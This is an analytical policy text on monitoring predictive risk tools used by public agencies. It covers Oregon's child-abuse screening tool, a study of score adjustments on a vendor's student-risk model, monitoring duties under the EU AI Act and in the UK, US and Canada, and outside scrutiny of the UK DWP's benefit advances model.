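Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool, which the state modelled on the AFST, began advising hotline staff in the autumn of 2018. Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Research Brief* lists outcomes the department hoped to see by December 2019. The brief acknowledges that it might be difficult to identify the effect of any one change. Besides introducing the tool, the state moved all its hotlines into one centre, changed its screening practice and hired new staff, 70 percent of them from outside child welfare, between October 2018 and June 2019.

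During the roll-out, screeners got access to the tool only after training, which they took in successive cohorts, so for some months trained and untrained screeners were answering the same hotline. Comparing their decisions by group could have separated the tool's effect from that of the other changes, provided the first cohorts did not differ much from the later ones.

Oregon stopped using the tool on 30 June 2022, and people disagreed at once about why. The department's spokesman, Jake Sunderland, told Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022) that the decision had nothing to do with racially biased results or with press coverage of biased algorithms. The state was adopting Structured Decision Making, a checklist that uses facts about the particular family, and could not fit the score into it. Senator Ron Wyden saw the decision as a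 response to his concerns, and said in a statement quoted in PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that he was glad the department was taking them seriously. There would have been less to argue about if the state had published a trigger for revising the tool, along with its results.

Replacing a model with a checklist does not end the need to monitor either, because staff fill in the checklist by hand and their answers can carry the same biases as their overrides. A checklist may also be less accurate. The Allegheny department's 2024 summary cites a California comparison in which 75 percent of the children whom a predictive model ranked as very high risk later entered foster care, against 50 percent of an equally large group identified by a Structured Decision Making assessment. One of the AFST's developers led that research. Because foster care is the agency's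 own decision, the result concerns accuracy more than fairness.

### When the vendor controls the model

Many agencies buy their model and cannot change its target, inputs or weights. They can only adjust the scores it produces. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tried six such adjustments on a model that flags new students at risk of not finishing their course, so that advisors can offer help. They used the records of 168,550 students at a college in Ontario. Because they could not experiment on the vendor's system, they built a replica and did not allow themselves to alter it.

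Before any adjustment, the model flagged 24 percent of domestic students and 8 percent of international students. It missed more than half of the international students who went on to fail, withdraw or transfer. The table shows what three of the adjustments did.

| Adjustment | Domestic flagged | International flagged | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
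|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Relabel borderline cases in favour of the "deprived" group | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Replace predictions that look biased | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Aim for the same flag rate in every group | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

The first two adjustments widened the gap in flag rates because, as implemented, both treated the smallest group as disadvantaged and changed its predictions from "at risk" to "likely to succeed". That group was international students, for whom the model already predicted success more often. The second adjustment left more than three-quarters of the struggling international students off the advisors' lists.

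The third brought the flag rates close together by flagging about half of all students. McConvey and colleagues calculate that at a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term. It misses few struggling students because it flags so many students, including half of the international students who would have succeeded anyway.

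Naming the right group as disadvantaged did not fully repair the first two methods. The researchers reran both with domestic students, who had the lower predicted success rate, as the disadvantaged group. Relabelling then cut the gap in flag rates from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but the share of struggling domestic students whom the system missed rose from 44 to 50 percent. The other method changed no predictions.

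The study covers one college and a replica, so the exact percentages will not carry over to other systems, but the mechanism probably will. An adjustment that starts from the scores uses no information about why the groups differ, and can only move errors from one group to another. The study uses the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the dashboard figures converge while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse.

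An agency that uses a vendor's model should write the triggers before it signs the contract. McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that set fairness thresholds, disclose the training data and the choice of inputs, provide for regular audits and remedies, and give the buyer a right to have the model retrained when circumstances change. An agency without those rights can still change its own default rules, guidance and services when a trigger is met. If the scores themselves are the problem, its only dependable remedy is to stop showing them to staff.

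## Who has to do the monitoring, and who can check it?

Allegheny County tracks its screeners' decisions voluntarily, and the DWP published its fairness figures only after long pressure from MPs and campaigners. Some agencies now have a legal duty to monitor the models they use, and others soon will. But most of these duties concern the model, and hardly any require an agency to count what happens to each group after staff make their decisions.

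### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. The Act's list of these, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system stays on the list even if a person makes the final decision. One example on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page is a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a case handler. The Commission counts it as high-risk because a flag can expose an applicant to scrutiny, delay or refusal. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines apply the same principle to every listed area.

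On that reading, Amsterdam's Smart Check would have been high-risk, and so would the DWP's advances model if the UK were still in the EU. A hotline tool like the AFST is harder to classify, because families do not apply for an investigation and it would be odd to call them eligible for one.

The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. An agency that builds its own model is both. The European Commission's *Article 72*, the current text of that part of the Act, requires providers to follow a written monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, so they can check whether it still complies with the Act. The original Act called for a binding template for the plan by February 2026, but the amended Act calls for guidance, including a template,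 by September 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must promptly tell the provider and the national supervisory authority, and suspend the system. Discrimination is a fundamental-rights matter, so a wide enough gap between groups could presumably trigger these duties, but nobody has defined how wide it must be.

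Article 26 has a weak point in tying a deployer's monitoring to the instructions. In Kentucky, the gap came from the judges' overrides, so a provider that monitored only its own system would have found nothing wrong. Article 26 would clearly require a deployer to look for that gap only if the instructions called for comparing overrides by group. An agency that buys a model can ask the provider to include that comparison in the instructions.

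The legal minimum of six months is also too short a time to keep the logs. The AFST predicts removal within two years. If an agency deleted its logs after six months, it would have to wait another 18 months to learn how the cases ended, and by then it would have no record of what staff saw. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, which for a model like this surely means more than two years.

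Agencies do not have to do any of this yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its researchers keep up to date.

| Date | What takes effect |
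|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Deployers may use sensitive data to look for bias |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas, including benefits |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' older systems to comply |

The chapter containing Article 72 has applied since August 2026. But Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until December 2027, so it probably has little practical effect before then.

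The August 2030 deadline gives some agencies a reason to put off the revisions that monitoring ought to prompt. A system already in use in December 2027 comes under the Act earlier only if its design changes significantly. An agency that leaves a biased model alone therefore has until 2030 to comply, while one that gives the model a new target outcome may have to comply at once. Simple retraining might not count as a change of design.

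The European Union lets equality bodies request any documents that providers and deployers keep under the AI Act. The requests go through the supervisory authority, which must obtain the documents if necessary. Equality bodies can also ask that authority to arrange technical tests of a system. Neither power helps much if the agency never compared its staff's decisions by group, because no document would contain the comparison and a test of the model would not show how those decisions differ.

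### The UK, the United States and Canada

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its main rule is the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty continues after a system's launch. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached it by never checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the vendor's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. But the duty does not specify what to measure, how often, or how large a gap is acceptable, so a department that has measured a gap, considered it seriously and kept the model may well have complied.

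Central government departments must also publish a transparency record for tools that influence decisions about the public. Trendall counted 125 records in April 2026, all but nine released since the start of 2025. The requirement to publish comes from government guidance, not statute. The DWP left 17 fields out of its record for the advances model, citing the freedom of information exemption for details that could hamper crime prevention. A reader of a transparency record cannot challenge that exemption as someone making a freedom of information request can. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework".

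Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. Like the 2024 memorandum it replaced, it does not govern county hotlines. It gave agencies a year to introduce minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. These practices include ongoing monitoring for adverse impacts, human oversight and a route of appeal. Agencies must stop using a high-impact system that falls short unless a senior official grants a waiver. M-25-21 drops the 2024 memorandum's separate requirement to assess equity and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

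Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to counties because it bars racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI also barred *disparate impact*, which is unjustified harm to one group, even without proof of intent. Since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, private individuals have been unable to sue under those regulations, so enforcement has depended on federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI rules. Federal agencies are now unlikely to investigate a racial gap in a county's screening decisions without evidence of intent.

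Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making suits decisions with a human in the loop better than most rules do, because it covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that make it. Federal departments must assess a system's likely impact before launch, test its data and model for unintended bias, and monitor outcomes on a schedule. Systems with more than a small impact also need a review by outside experts. Departments choose which outcomes to monitor and for which groups. The directive does not cover provincial agencies, which run child protection.

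### When the agency does not know who belongs to which group

Even under these duties, an agency can't find a racial gap if it doesn't record race. US child-protection agencies do record it, but the DWP could analyse only one protected characteristic, age. In evidence that Trendall quotes, Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

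That is too strong, because the department could run a survey. Suppose it asks 500 people whom the model referred, and 500 drawn from everyone it scored, to state their ethnicity in confidence. If 30 percent of the referred people and 20 percent of all scored people are from ethnic minorities, then people from ethnic minorities are referred at about (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80), or 1.71, times the rate of everyone else, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.28 to 2.29. Refusals could skew this estimate, but it would still be better than having none.

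Another option is to infer ethnicity from names and addresses, but wrong guesses can make the gap in referral rates look smaller or larger than it is. If two groups of equal size have referral rates of 30 and 20 percent and the method mislabels a fifth of each at random, the measured rates are 28 and 22 percent, so a 10-point gap looks like 6. The gap can look larger if the agency guesses from neighbourhood alone, labelling everyone in a poor area as group A and everyone else as group B. Suppose that 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B live in poor areas, and that staff refer 30 percent of people there and 10 percent elsewhere, whatever their group. The true rates are 26 percent for A and 14 percent for B, but the agency would report 30 and 10 percent, so a 12-point gap would look like 20.

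Collecting the data has risks too. People who distrust an agency may fear, with some reason, that it will use their answers against them. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had unlawfully used applicants' nationality to select childcare-benefit claims for checks.

The EU has tried to allow checks for bias while preventing misuse of sensitive data. The new Article 4a of its AI Act (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) lets deployers use data such as ethnicity, religion or health to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act gave that permission only to providers of high-risk systems. An agency that uses such data must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also limit re-use, pseudonymise the records, control who sees them and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

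Two of the conditions could hinder good monitoring. An agency that deletes the data after a correction cannot easily tell whether the correction lasted, and Amsterdam's correction did not last. Article 4a also forbids giving other parties access to the data. Read literally, this would stop an agency from using the permission to share individual records with a university team or an outside auditor, who would need another legal basis. The article explicitly does not require deployers to look for bias, so an agency may lawfully hold the data it needs and never run the comparison.

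### Outside scrutiny of the DWP

The DWP's advances model has had more outside scrutiny than most welfare algorithms. The Public Accounts Committee concluded, partly from evidence given by the Public Law Project, that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The DWP admitted that its pilot had not worked well at first, and promised to try future models on small groups and to publish fairness analyses with its accounts for 2023–24. It declined to tell the committee more about how it would prevent unfair effects, and detailed results did not appear until July 2025.

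The department did an internal analysis in February 2024, and the Public Law Project obtained the 11-page document under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly reports that the analysis did not cover race, sex, religion or sexual orientation, and that redactions hid which age groups and nationalities the model referred most. Officials said they made the redactions to stop people from gaming the system. That is a fair reason to hide a model's inputs, but it is hard to see how a claimant could exploit a ratio for people aged 55 to 65, which the department itself published in 2025.

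According to the 2024 document, the model would be reassessed every quarter, with a decision each time on whether to keep it running. The 2025 assessment treats a whole year as one period, so outsiders cannot see whether any ratio changed between quarters. Computer Weekly asked whether the department had studied employees' tendency to trust a computer's suggestions, and got no reply. This risk is smaller here because employees review requests blind.

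Big Brother Watch used internal documents to argue that the model is "riddled with algorithmic bias". It also reported that the DWP had gone to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, and that the department now withholds information it once disclosed. A gap in referral rates does not prove bias, but the group's main demand is a halt to any tool with unexplained bias, which would at least make the department responsible for explaining a gap. As things stand, though, the DWP would also decide whether its own explanation was good enough.

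The IMA could have supplied an independent judgment. Its officials visited the department and saw classified information that they cannot publish. In August 2026 the IMA decided to take no further action because it was satisfied that EU citizens were not "at any increased risk of experiencing disadvantage" from the model. Its published reasons do not support so broad a conclusion. They rest mainly on the assurance that nationality is not an input, which does not rule out a gap like the department's own ratio of 2.27 for non-UK nationals. The IMA may have seen a separate figure for EU citizens that settles the matter, but if so, nobody outside can check it. The IMA also cited reports by the NAO and the data protection regulator, along with two documents the department wrote itself, its fairness assessment and its heavily redacted transparency record.

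The same questions are about to arise for a larger programme. In its Targeted Case Reviews, the DWP asks people already on Universal Credit for documents to check their payments. Big Brother Watch expects the department to review more than two million people by the end of the decade. One man told the group that the demands had put him under serious "psychological strain". In October 2026 a minister listed these reviews among the department's anti-fraud measures, in the same answer to UK Parliament that gave no referral rates by group. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK reported that the DWP was testing an AI model to choose which claims to review. This does not necessarily contradict the minister's answer, which covered only referrals for fraud investigation.

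The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a project page from an advice charity, explains that a case may be at risk because the claimant is getting too much or too little. A single hit rate would mix the two. Suppose reviewers find errors in 30 percent of cases in each of two groups, but two-thirds of the errors in group A are underpayments and nearly all of those in group B are overpayments. The equal hit rates would hide that the reviews mostly help group A and mostly cost group B money. The department could publish the two kinds of error separately, by group, before it moves the model beyond a trial. A team at York Law School, working with the charity, spent two years studying how claimants experience the reviews and reported in September 2026. Interviews like theirs can reveal burdens that referral rates don't measure.

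### Independence and access

The people with the best access to the data usually have the most to lose from a bad result. The DWP wrote its own fairness assessment, and two of the AFST's developers co-wrote the longest study of its effects. The ACLU's auditors had no such stake, but they worked with reports from before the tool existed, so they could study only its recommendations, not what staff did with them. The IMA was independent and had access, but it could not publish what it saw.

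Evaluations by developers are still worth having. Developers know where the records are faulty, and some have published unfavorable results about their own work, as in the study of Allegheny's housing model. The greater danger is choices that readers cannot see, such as the start date, how groups are defined and which comparisons to leave out. In Allegheny, such choices were enough to make the raw gap narrow in one study and double in another. An agency can reduce the danger by publishing its measures and group definitions before the results come in, and by giving an outside team the same records to rerun the analysis. Paying for an outside evaluation helps less if the agency still picks the questions and can delay the report.

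People affected by these decisions see very little of this. The EU's rules will help somewhat. Deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and the European Commission's *Article 86* gives anyone seriously affected by such a decision a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets people contest significant automated decisions, but only those made without meaningful human involvement. Because an employee decides every advance request, a refused claimant probably cannot use the Act to challenge the model.

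In Pittsburgh, the AFST score presumably plays no part in a removal hearing, because the investigator never sees it. The family therefore has no obvious occasion to dispute the records behind it. Even a full explanation would not tell a parent whether staff refer families like theirs more often than others with the same score. Similarly, a 60-year-old claimant might learn why the DWP checked her request, agree that each reason was sensible, and still not know that the model refers people her age nearly three times as often as people in their late thirties. She can find that out only if the department publishes its figures by group.
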